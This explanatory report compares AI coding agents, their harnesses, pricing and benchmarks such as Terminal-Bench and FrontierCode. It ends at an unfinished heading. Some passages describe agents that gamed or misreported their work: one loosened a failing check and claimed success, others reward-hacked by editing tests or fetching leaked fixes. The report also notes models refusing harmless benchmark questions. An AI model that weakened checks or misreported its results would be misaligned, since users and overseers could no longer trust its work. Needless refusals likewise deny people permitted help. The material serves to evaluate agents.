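# Competition between AI labs in coding agents: which product is best, whether leads last, and whether the gaps are closing

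## What is a coding agent, and who makes the main ones?

A coding agent is an AI product that carries out programming tasks over many steps. It reads a software project's files, edits them, runs commands, checks the results and returns the finished change to the user. Earlier AI tools for programmers mostly suggested the next few lines of code as someone typed, while an agent takes on a whole job, such as fixing a bug or moving a service to a new database. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Google, Meta, several Chinese companies and a few companies that started out making code editors sell competing products. The leading makers release new AI models for these products every couple of months. It is hard to say which product is best, partly because each one bundles several things under one name.

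### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a small company keeps its invoicing software on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. The software's monthly report leaves out some invoices from the last day of the month, so an employee files an issue, which is roughly a bug report. A developer opens a coding agent and types "fix this issue".

The AI model normally runs on the AI company's servers, separate from the program on her computer. The program first assembles a long piece of text, the prompt. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), Bolin, one of Codex's engineers, explains that the prompt holds standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. The program sends all this to the model, which can return either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool. Here the first reply is a request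 to read the issue. The program runs that command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back.

In its next reply, the model asks the program to search the project for "monthly report". The search finds two files, and the model asks to open them in the following reply. One file contains a comparison that keeps only invoices dated before midnight at the start of the 31st. The model requests an edit that changes "before" to "before or at", along with a new test that checks whether an invoice from 3 p.m. on the 31st appears in the report. The program runs the tests, and the new one fails. The program adds the failure message to the prompt, as it does with everything else, and the model's next edit moves the cutoff to midnight at the start of the next month, which makes all the tests pass.

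At that point the agent can open a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase that the project's owners can merge or reject. The pull request shows the edited lines next to the old ones, with a description. The model then writes a closing message instead of another tool request, and control returns to the developer.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Each step depends on what the previous one returned, so nobody scripts the order in advance. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Without the failure message from the tests, the first, wrong edit would have gone into the pull request.

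A passing test is weak evidence that a coding agent has done its job. OpenChamber's *AI coding agents in 2026* (2026), a guide to 36 tools published by a company that makes one of them, opens with an example of an agent that fixes a failing test and reports success, but also loosens the check that caught the bug. The developer discovers this only by reading the changed lines. Any assessment of a coding agent should therefore include the time people spend reviewing its work.

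### The model and the harness

The model is the trained AI system that produces the replies, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. It stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that the company sets during training and that do not change while customers use the model. Putting a project's files in the prompt affects the output for that request but does not change the weights.

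The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, files, memory and instructions. Claude Code and the Codex CLI (command-line interface, a program operated by typing commands) are both harnesses. A model without a harness can only return text. The harness opens files and runs tests, and it controls what the model sees and which actions need a human's approval. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user has to approve every file edit and command, while in its auto mode a separate classifier checks most actions and blocks the risky ones.

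The model and the harness can be used separately. Users can point the Codex CLI at any server that follows the same interface, according to Bolin. DeepSeek and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, have each published an open-source harness, and DeepSeek's comes with the formula that an agent equals a model plus a harness, as rickhigh notes in the newsletter post *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed*. A score for "Claude" or "GPT" on a coding test therefore means little unless the reader knows which harness the tester used.

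### Tokens and reasoning effort

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) gives the programming words "const" and "await" as examples of single tokens. The software converts each token to a number before the model processes it. The model produces output one token at a time, so a 200-token reply takes 200 passes through the weights. Makers charge by the token, at a higher rate for output than for input (what the model reads). Reasoning, tool requests and messages to the user all count as output.

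Each call in the loop sends the whole conversation so far, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. In an invented session of 20 calls, where the prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 each time, the model reads 580,000 tokens, of which only 48,000 are new. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so the reading alone would cost $4.64 without caching. It also lists $0.20 per million for cached tokens, which the server has already processed and stored. With perfect caching, the same reading would cost about 49 cents, excluding any charge for storage. Small decisions in a harness, such as changing the order in which tools are listed between calls, can break the cache and lose that saving.

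A model also has a context window, which is the most tokens it can handle in one call. When a long session approaches this limit, the harness usually replaces the conversation with a summary. This loses details, and Anthropic warns that they may include instructions from early in the session.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks, and so how much a task costs. In a coding agent, according to Anthropic, higher effort also makes Claude read more files, run more checks and get further through a task before coming back to the user. Raising the effort doesn't change the price per token, but it changes how many tokens the task uses. It makes sense to raise the effort if the agent skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and to choose a stronger model if the agent had everything it needed and made a clear attempt but still got the answer wrong.

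More effort does not reliably produce a better result, though, according to OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*, which adds that Astra at low effort can outperform the cheaper Sol at high effort. Anthropic similarly argues that a more expensive model can cost less on a hard task because it needs fewer steps. That is plausible, but its supporting curves are illustrations rather than measurements, and Anthropic has a financial interest in the claim because it sells the more expensive model.

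### The surface and the plan

Customers use a coding agent through a terminal (a window for typed commands), a code editor, a desktop app, or a website that runs the agent on a remote machine. Claude Code runs the same loop in all of them, but they differ in where the code runs and how closely a person can follow the work. Someone who wants to watch each edit will probably prefer an editor, while someone who wants to hand over several tasks and do something else is better off running the agent remotely.

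A coding agent's plan sets its price and usage limits. OpenAI lists Codex as part of every ChatGPT plan, but the Free and Go plans leave out the cloud version. *Codex Pricing* listed the Plus plan at $20 a month as of June 2026. A Plus subscriber can send an estimated 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in a five-hour window, or 350 to 3,000 to the much smaller GPT-6 Luna, and a weekly limit may also apply. The ranges are wide because the work needed for one message can vary from renaming a variable to an afternoon of debugging.

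Companies often pay by use instead. OpenAI says Codex costs an average of roughly $100 to $200 per developer per month, and a typical task on GPT-6.2 Sol uses 2 to 15 credits. Credit rates and dollar prices for the earlier GPT-6 Sol suggest that a credit is worth about 4 cents, so that task would cost about 8 to 60 cents.

Plans also affect which model people use. Anthropic's *Model configuration* describes Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 as the most capable models in Claude Code, but neither is the default on any plan, and using them costs extra on some plans. Anthropic recommends starting with the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding, even now that Fable 5.2 is out. Headlines about the top model can therefore be about one that many Claude Code users rarely use.

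### The main products in December 2026

The research firm Amplifying tracks coding agents and the models behind them in two directories, the *Coding Agents Index* and the *Coding Models Index*. The table combines the directories' November 2026 listings with information from the makers' own pages.

| Product | Maker | Recent models | Main forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Terminal, editor, desktop, cloud |
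| Codex | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Terminal, editor, desktop, cloud |
| Antigravity | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Editor |
| Jules | Google | Gemini models | Cloud |
| Muse Code | Meta | Muse Wonder, Muse Wonder Full, Muse Spark 1.3 | Terminal |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub, owned by Microsoft | Models from several labs | Editor, terminal, cloud |
| Cursor | Anysphere, owned by SpaceX | Composer 2.5, Grok 4.7, other labs' models | Editor, terminal, cloud |
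| Devin | Cognition | Other labs' models, including GPT-6 Astra | Cloud, editor, terminal |
| Qwen Code | Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | Terminal |
| Kimi Code | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Terminal |
| ZCode | Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | Desktop, terminal, cloud |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta train the models that their agents run on. OpenAI uses the name Codex for a family of products. It launched a separate Codex app for the Mac in February 2026, and in July that app became the ChatGPT desktop app, with Chat, Work and Codex side by side, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Google offers Antigravity, an editor for directing agents, and Jules, which works in the background on a customer's GitHub projects. Google also has a newer model family than the one in the table, since Anthropic's comparison for Fable 5.2 includes a model called Gemini 4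 Carbon.

Meta entered the market late, releasing Muse Code in August 2026 as an early beta that runs in the terminal. Engadget's *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent* presented it as a competitor to Claude Code and Codex. Meta has since added the Muse Wonder models. It offers the strongest of them, Muse Wonder Full, only to Muse Code subscribers, so developers cannot pay by the token to use it in another harness.

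According to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*, Cursor built its business on an editor that relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both suppliers then became direct competitors. Cursor confirms that SpaceX has acquired it, and The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* dates the closing to August 14, 2026. Cursor has its own coding model, Composer 2.5, and presents Grok 4.6 as an early look at what it can build with SpaceX. It is changing from a reseller into part of a company that trains large models, so older descriptions of it are out of date.

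GitHub Copilot and Devin still work more like resellers of other companies' models. Copilot lets customers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an executive at Cognition, which makes Devin, says the company planned to offer the model in Devin on launch day. Such companies can switch suppliers whenever a better model appears, but they pay a rival for every token. Cognition also owns the editor formerly called Windsurf, which it now ships as Devin Desktop.

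The Chinese makers mostly train their own models, and many publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Besides the three in the table, Chinese products include DeepSeek Harness, Xiaomi's MiMo Code and ByteDance's editor Trae. Some of the models are very cheap. Xiaomi charges $0.87 per million output tokens for MiMo-V2.6 Pro, compared with $40 for Fable 5.2. Kimi K3 is more expensive. Amplifying listed it in August at $15, more than OpenAI was charging for GPT-6.1 Sol in October. Not every Chinese model is open. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on November 23 without its weights and plans to publish them after further safety testing.

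### Strongest model, best product, biggest seller

Arguments about who is winning tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

A model's strength depends on its weights, and testers try to compare models by giving them the same tasks under the same conditions. The labs' announcements are a poor guide to which model is strongest. In September OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the best model for software engineering to date. In November Anthropic published a table in which Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on both coding benchmarks listed, but Codex now offers GPT-6.2 Astra, which the table doesn't include.

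The best product for a given user depends on the model, the harness, the surface, the plan and the user's own code. A subscriber on a $20 plan who runs out of Astra messages by mid-morning may get more done with a weaker model and a higher usage limit. An agent that finishes in four minutes but leaves an hour of cleanup is a poor choice for almost anyone, even if its model scores well.

A coding agent's sales, measured in revenue and customers, depend partly on price, company purchasing and habit. The Decoder reports that Cursor had reached $3 billion in annualized revenue by the end of April 2026 while still relying mainly on models bought from its competitors.

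## How do benchmarks score coding agents, and how far can the scores be trusted?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A tester gives the same tasks to several coding agents and reports each one's pass rate, the share of attempts that meet the rule. Testers call this figure pass@1 when each attempt counts by itself. The pass rates show fairly well which agents did better on these tasks at these settings. Whether a result carries over to customers' own tasks depends on how many tasks the benchmark has, how well the scoring rule separates good work from bad, and whether the agents could get the answers without working them out.

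### SWE-bench and its loss of standing

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for most later benchmarks. Each task is an issue that developers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. A script then runs hidden tests on the agent's change. Some of these tests failed before the real fix and should now pass, while others passed both before and after it and should still pass. The agent fails the task if any of these tests fail.

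The developers wrote most of those tests to check their own fix, so some of them reject other correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and released the 500 that looked sound as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became the usual headline number in model announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting them.

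OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix under any other name fails. Another task describes only one of the three problems that the original change fixed, but its tests check all three.

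The other problem was contamination, meaning the models had been trained on the answers. The tasks come from public code, which labs also use as training data. OpenAI had one model question others about the tasks, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of the real fixes. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.

The audit implies that at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. By June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, so the model failed only 25 tasks and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of those may be very hard rather than faulty, and a strong model can sometimes guess what a badly written test requires. But memorized answers probably explain some of the passes, and the score doesn't show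 how many.

### Three tests in current use

**Terminal-Bench** tests agents on work done by typing commands. Each task has a sealed-off computer environment, an instruction, a set of tests, and a human-checked solution, which shows that the task is possible. The Terminal-Bench team released the first 80 tasks in May 2025. In one, the agent had to fit two peaks in a light spectrum, using a file with unusual units. An early agent looked for the peaks in the wrong places, got impossible values and accepted them anyway. It failed the task because the tests check the result.

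The current version, 4.1, has 66 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, scientific computing, security and system administration. Each attempt either passes or fails, and agents get up to eight hours per task.

Writing such tasks without mistakes is hard. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that faulty tasks distort agents' scores more than their ranking.

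For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks: two that every recent model solved every time, two that models refused to do, two whose solutions were public, and two with problems the team couldn't fix. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX's AI division help pay for the leaderboard runs. This is a conflict of interest, although it helps that the funders compete with one another.

**FrontierCode** grades whether a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, would merge the agent's change. Cognition, the company behind Devin, made it. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the original tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. They divided their grading criteria into blocking checks, which a change must pass, and non-blocking checks for matters such as style.

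One task asks for a helper called LOG_WARNING that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output looks the same on screen, so an ordinary test suite would have passed the code. The maintainer still made using the helper for every line a blocking check, because otherwise anyone who later changed where warnings go would redirect only the first line.

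Version 2.0 has 132 tasks. An attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero. An attempt that passes them all scores at least 70%, and the non-blocking checks determine how much of the remaining 30% it gets. An agent that passes all the blocking checks on 60% of its attempts therefore scores between 42% and 60% overall.

Cognition keeps the tasks private, which protects them from leaking into training data but also prevents outsiders from checking them. Cognition is also hardly neutral, since it sells a rival agent and buys models from the labs it ranks. Silas Alberti, who co-wrote FrontierCode, is the Cognition executive featured in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story that presents Claude Fable 5 as the first model he would trust to run overnight. None of this shows that the rankings favour anyone, but Cognition's main quality claim needs an outside check. Lu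 and colleagues advertise an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but describe it in one place as fewer wrong solutions accepted and in another as fewer grading errors of every kind.

**SWE-Atlas-QnA**, from the data company Scale AI, has 124 questions about 11 real codebases. The agent has to run the software, trace what it does and write an explanation. In one sample question from Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a developer's tool for testing website speed reports connection times of exactly zero after the first request, and the developer asks whether the measurement is broken. The measurement is correct because the tool is reusing the first connection. A full answer also has to explain several other oddities in the same output.

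In *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), an AI model checks each answer against a list of about ten required points, and missing one point fails the whole answer. An agent that got each of ten points right 95% of the time, independently, would pass only about 60% of the questions, even though nearly all its answers would be mostly right. On a question about misdirected email replies, GPT-5.4 set up a database, reproduced the fault and traced four replies through the system, but it failed because it never tried an address that matched nobody.

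### From three tests to one number

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs all three benchmarks and averages the scores into its Coding Agent Index. Each row is a model in a particular harness at a particular reasoning effort, such as GPT-6 Astra in Codex at maximum effort. The agent attempts each task three times. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the benchmarks have equal weight but different numbers of tasks, so a single Terminal-Bench task is worth half a point on the index, twice as much as a FrontierCode task.

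The index is seven months old and has had eight versions:

| Version | In use (2026) | Code changes | Terminal tasks | Codebase questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May–June | SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 1.1 | June–July | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | No change |
| 1.2 | July | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | One missing point now fails the answer |
| 1.3 | July–August | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Pass rule refined |
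| 1.4 | August–September | DeepSWE 1.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, with reward-hacking checks | No change |
| 1.5 | September–October | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 as judge |
| 2.0 | October–November | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Luna as judge, 127 points reworded |
| 2.1 | Since November | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | No change |

SWE-Atlas-QnA is the only test that has stayed throughout, and its grading has changed four times. Most of these revisions look like improvements, since they replaced tests that had become too easy or too easy to game. But they also mean that readers can't treat the difference between a score from May and one from November as progress. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* similarly warns against comparing scores across versions.

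### The September 2026 rescoring

In early September 2026, a 3-point gap between two leading coding agents disappeared within days, after Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relayed the first scores, 67 for GPT-6 Astra in Codex and 70 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.1. The version history suggests that these came from version 1.4 of the index. By September 9 the index was at version 1.5, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported 62 for both agents.

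Astra's new score of 62% is the average of its scores on DeepSWE (68%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (56%) and SWE-Atlas-QnA (62%).

| Agent | First score | Score on September 9 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 67 | 62 | $7.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 70 | 62 | About $12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 67 | 60 | About $10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 55 | About $6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 in Muse Code | About 67 | 54 | – |

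The approximate costs are calculated from the percentages Artificial Analysis gives relative to Astra. These are also the latest index scores available in writing, because Artificial Analysis shows the version 2.1 results only in charts. The scores predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and all three parts of the index have changed since then, so they are weak evidence of who leads in December.

Most of the fall came from the harder terminal tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* has Astra at 87.4% on the older version. A drop from there to 56% would by itself take about 10 points off the index, but Astra lost only 5. The other two tests must therefore have given back about 16 points between them, presumably because of the new DeepSWE environments and the new judge for the codebase questions. (This is rough, since the 87.4% comes from a different leaderboard.)

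Meta's agent, Muse Spark 1.3, lost the most, falling from level with Astra to 8 points behind. It solved only 14.5% of the tasks on the public leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, so the first score would have badly misled someone who cares mainly about terminal work. An average also hides reversals between agents on individual benchmarks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, still beat Astra on DeepSWE, by 72% to 68%.

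### What a 3-point lead is worth

Even if the tests stay the same, a score depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers happened to pick. A different 66 terminal tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. For a benchmark with n pass-or-fail tasks and a pass rate of p, the likely size of this sampling error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n).

With Astra's September results, that gives standard errors of 6.1 points for Terminal-Bench (66 tasks), 4.4 for DeepSWE (113 tasks) and 4.4 for SWE-Atlas-QnA. These errors partly cancel when the three scores are averaged, so the standard error of the index is √(6.1² + 4.4² + 4.4²) / 3, or about 2.9 points. Doubling it gives the usual 95% margin of about ±6 points for one agent.

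The formula assumes one attempt per task. Making three attempts narrows the margin, but three attempts at 124 questions provide much less information than 372 different questions would, because an agent mostly solves the same tasks each time and fails the same ones. In the SWE-Atlas results from Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-5.4 passed 43% of attempts and passed 29% of tasks all three times. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would have passed only about 8% of tasks all three times. With three attempts per task, the margin for the index probably falls to about 5 points.

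Published margins of error are often narrower because they measure a different kind of uncertainty. Snorkel AI gives Astra 58.2% ± 2.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but that margin covers only the variation between runs on the same 66 tasks. It is suitable for predicting the result of a rerun but too small for predicting how Astra would do on new tasks.

When two agents take the same tests, part of the error in their scores cancels out in the comparison. If the terminal tasks include more database work than usual and both agents are good at databases, both scores rise and the gap between them stays about the same. The margin of error on the gap depends on how often the agents split on a task, with one passing and the other failing. For two agents scoring about 62, the margin would be about 8 points if their results were unrelated, and about 5 if they split on one task in five. For a 3-point lead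 to exceed the margin, they would have to split on only about one task in 15.

So the lead of 70 to 67 in the first September scoring was weak evidence that the leader was better. If the two agents got different results on a fifth of the tasks, a 3-point lead makes it about 87% likely that the leader is better at tasks of this kind, assuming no other information. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a tool but a poor one for a headline, especially on a leaderboard with a dozen agents, where several gaps of that size will arise by luck. The tie at 62 likewise doesn't show that the two agents are equal, since either could be several points better. The gap in cost per task, about $7 against $12, is much larger in proportion, and a buyer in September could have relied on it with more confidence.

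### Reward hacking and leaked answers

Reward hacking means earning a score without doing the task as intended, for example by editing the tests or looking up the answer. It inflates some agents' scores more than others', because some do it more.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five terminal benchmarks and found that frontier models could hack 323 of them, or 16%, given only the task description. That figure doesn't show how often agents hack tasks during ordinary runs.

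SWE-bench Pro, the test OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, suggests the damage can be large. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original setup left each project's full change history in the agent's environment, so an agent could look up the real fix. The center's repair hides the history and restricts network access. Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) describes a corrected version from three Chinese research institutions, on which one of the top-ranked models lost 21.48 points. That drop is about seven times the 3-point lead in the September example.

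Sometimes the people who submit an agent are at fault, which the Terminal-Bench team calls cheating and treats separately. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program file, and the team removed the agent from the leaderboard. Another had uploaded the test files along with its agent, which it said was an accident. A third agent, ForgeCode, downloaded solutions from the internet and put them into its instruction file, and the team changed the scores for those attempts to zero.

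For its current index, Artificial Analysis has an AI judge read the full log of every Terminal-Bench attempt that passes. An attempt scores zero if the agent tampered with the grading, copied the reference solution or fetched the answer from outside. Agents may read a library's documentation, and an attempt still counts if the agent searched for a solution, found nothing and then solved the task. That is generous but sensible, since the score then reflects real work. FrontierCode's own scanner automatically gives zero to any attempt that used the original fix and sends doubtful cases to a judge. Version 4.1 of Terminal-Bench also runs the agent's code in a separate process during grading, where it has less chance to interfere with the result.

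These checks work best on actions that appear in an agent's log, and an answer remembered from training may leave no trace there. SWE-Atlas-QnA is the most exposed of the three tests to memorization because Scale AI's *SWE-Atlas QnA* publishes the questions, reference answers and grading points together. Raghavendra and colleagues screened the other two parts of the SWE Atlas suite for memorized solutions and found no clear sign of them, but they report no such screen for SWE-Atlas-QnA.

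Comparing scores on public and unpublished questions would help show whether leaked answers inflate them. For *SWE Atlas*, Mercor reports a top score of 40.0% on an extended set that includes 50 tasks outside the public set, and 52.7% on the 124 public questions alone. Leaked answers could explain this gap, but so could the 50 additional tasks being harder, and these two scores aren't enough to tell which.

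### When a model refuses the task

Some benchmark tasks involve security work, such as finding a flaw in a program, and AI companies train their models to refuse some of this work or block it with filters. When a company's filter stops an attempt, Artificial Analysis reruns it up to ten times and scores it zero if the filter still stops it. When the model refuses and the attempt ends, the attempt gets a zero without a rerun. If the harness switches to a weaker model that finishes the task, Artificial Analysis scores the attempt as usual.

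Counting refusals as failures can greatly lower a model's score. On Scale Labs' SWE-Atlas-QnA leaderboard, Anthropic's new top model, Claude Fable 5, scored 39%, while the older Opus 4.8 scored 57%. Scale saw an unusual number of refusals on questions it considered harmless and marked them as failures. A reader who looked only at the scores would have concluded that Fable 5 was much worse than Opus 4.8 at understanding code.

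*The Batch*, an AI newsletter, collected similar cases in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. On a set of graduate-level science questions run by the testing company Vals AI, Fable 5 got 93% and came second when a weaker Claude model answered whatever it refused. When refusals counted as failures, it got 56% and came 94th. Counting refusals as failures lowered its overall score on Vals AI's suite only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so refusals greatly affect its scores in only a few subjects.

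Counting refusals as failures makes sense for customers, who get nothing from a model that won't answer, but less sense for measuring what the model can do. A score that includes a fallback model's answers is harder to interpret because it reflects the work of two models. The fallback's share may be small. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that fallback models produced about 4% of the output on its more general Intelligence Index. On the Coding Agent Index, blocked attempts can lower an agent's score by no more than their share of all attempts, so if filters and refusals block 2% of attempts, the agent loses at most 2 points.

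### Which scores the labs publish

A lab that announces a model chooses which test results to publish and which competitors to include. It has usually run more tests than it publishes, and its choices probably favor its own model.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* leads its coding results for Fable 5.2 with FrontierSWE v2, where the model scored 69.9% to GPT-6 Astra's 65.5%. The Coding Agent Index doesn't include that test. Anthropic's selection of results wasn't entirely flattering, since it also published a loss to Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business workflows.

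Labs also test their rivals' models, and their scores can differ from the ones the rivals report. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists two scores for Anthropic's Mythos 5, 84.3% from OpenAI and 88.0% from Anthropic, which used a different harness. OpenAI reported 88.8% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol leads by 4.5 points on OpenAI's figure for Mythos 5 but by only 0.8 on Anthropic's. Such a difference can arise without either lab doing anything improper.

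OpenAI made a strong case for dropping SWE-bench Verified, and it named its own GPT-5.2 among the contaminated models, but it also had something to gain from dropping the test. Four months later, Claude models held the top four places on the leaderboard that Digital Applied cites, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%.

Outside testers also select which results to report. Cognition runs each model at several effort levels and reports the best result, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Picking the highest of several noisy results raises a score slightly, and raises it more for models with many effort settings. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 before release with Anthropic's cooperation. Early access lets a tester publish on launch day, when public attention is highest, but it also gives the tester a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

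## How much of the difference comes from the harness rather than the model?

Testers measure how much the harness contributes to a coding agent's score by running one model in several harnesses on the same tasks. With strong models, changing the harness usually moves the pass rate by a few points, about as much as the gap between the leading agents. A few pairings of model and harness perform very badly. The choice of harness often affects cost more than quality.

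### How a harness can change the result

A harness controls what text the model receives. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two versions of a harness using the same model, with context limited to 20,480 tokens, far less than most current models can handle. One version sent the full conversation in order, while the other shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the work stalled or repeated itself. The model fully solved 43 of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the first version and 72 with the second. The gain in ordinary use is probably much smaller, since few people run agents with so little context.

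The harness also sets the format for edits and determines what happens when the model gets that format wrong. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Kimi K3 had to repair a payments system. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, Kimi worked out a design but sent an edit request with the new text missing. It kept repeating the request until OpenHands ended the run, with no code written. Kimi passed the task with the same design in two other harnesses.

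Time limits and retries matter too. Pi, a small open-source harness, sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 of its runs in the same study hung on their final command. Another harness, openJiuwen, prompted the model to continue whenever a reply hit the length limit. This kept 100 runs from ending early, and 48 of them earned at least some credit.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line, then added one part at a time and tested each version on 200 tasks that involve writing a whole program. The parts that helped most reliably were separate tools for reading and editing files, and sub-agents (extra runs of the model, each with a fresh prompt) for narrow jobs such as testing the program or reviewing it before submission. Summarizing long sessions and using sub-agents for broad roles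 such as design or code writing sometimes lowered the score. All the parts together added 7.4 points to Qwen3.7-Max's score and 6.2 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

### One model in several harnesses

The Terminal-Bench team has its own neutral harness, Terminus 2. Its members ran six models both in Terminus 2 and in the harness sold by the model's maker, on version 2.1 of the benchmark:

| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
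|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex) | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% (Claude Code) | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% (Claude Code) | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Each score varies by 2 to 3 points between runs, so the difference between harnesses could be chance for Fable 5 but probably isn't for GPT-5.5. The harness also affects which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 leads by 0.3 points when each model runs in its maker's harness, but Fable 5 leads by 2.2 when both run in Terminus 2.

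Differences between harnesses are much larger for some older models. Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.4 at 77.3% in Codex and 54.8% in Terminus 2. Its figures also show that such comparisons can reverse when the benchmark is repaired. Claude Opus 4.6 did 4.9 points worse in Claude Code than in Terminus 2 on version 2.0 of the benchmark, but 6.3 points better on the repaired version 2.1.

GPT-6 Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in two other harnesses than in Codex, its maker's own. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark in mini-SWE-agent for its general Intelligence Index and in the maker's harness for its coding index. Astra reportedly scored 59% in mini-SWE-agent and 56% in Codex. The gap is only two tasks out of 66, which would be weak evidence by itself, but Li and colleagues found the same pattern on 63 of the tasks, with Astra solving 38 in Pi and 35 in Codex. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in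 OpenHands and 31 in Claude Code, although Claude Code was its best harness on the study's two other benchmarks.

Results are similar for cheaper models. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a paper from the research institute imec, tested two open-weight models on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro in Codex, Claude Code and Pi. Qwen3.8-27B solved between 28 and 33 tasks depending on the harness, and GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32 or 33.

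In July 2026, Artificial Analysis tested Claude Opus 4.7 in three harnesses, Claude Code, Cursor's command-line tool and the open-source OpenCode, and published the scores as a chart in *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*. A newer comparison uses GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, both at maximum effort, and includes Cognition's Devin. In late November, Artificial Analysis still listed the results of that comparison as coming soon.

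### How much of this is chance?

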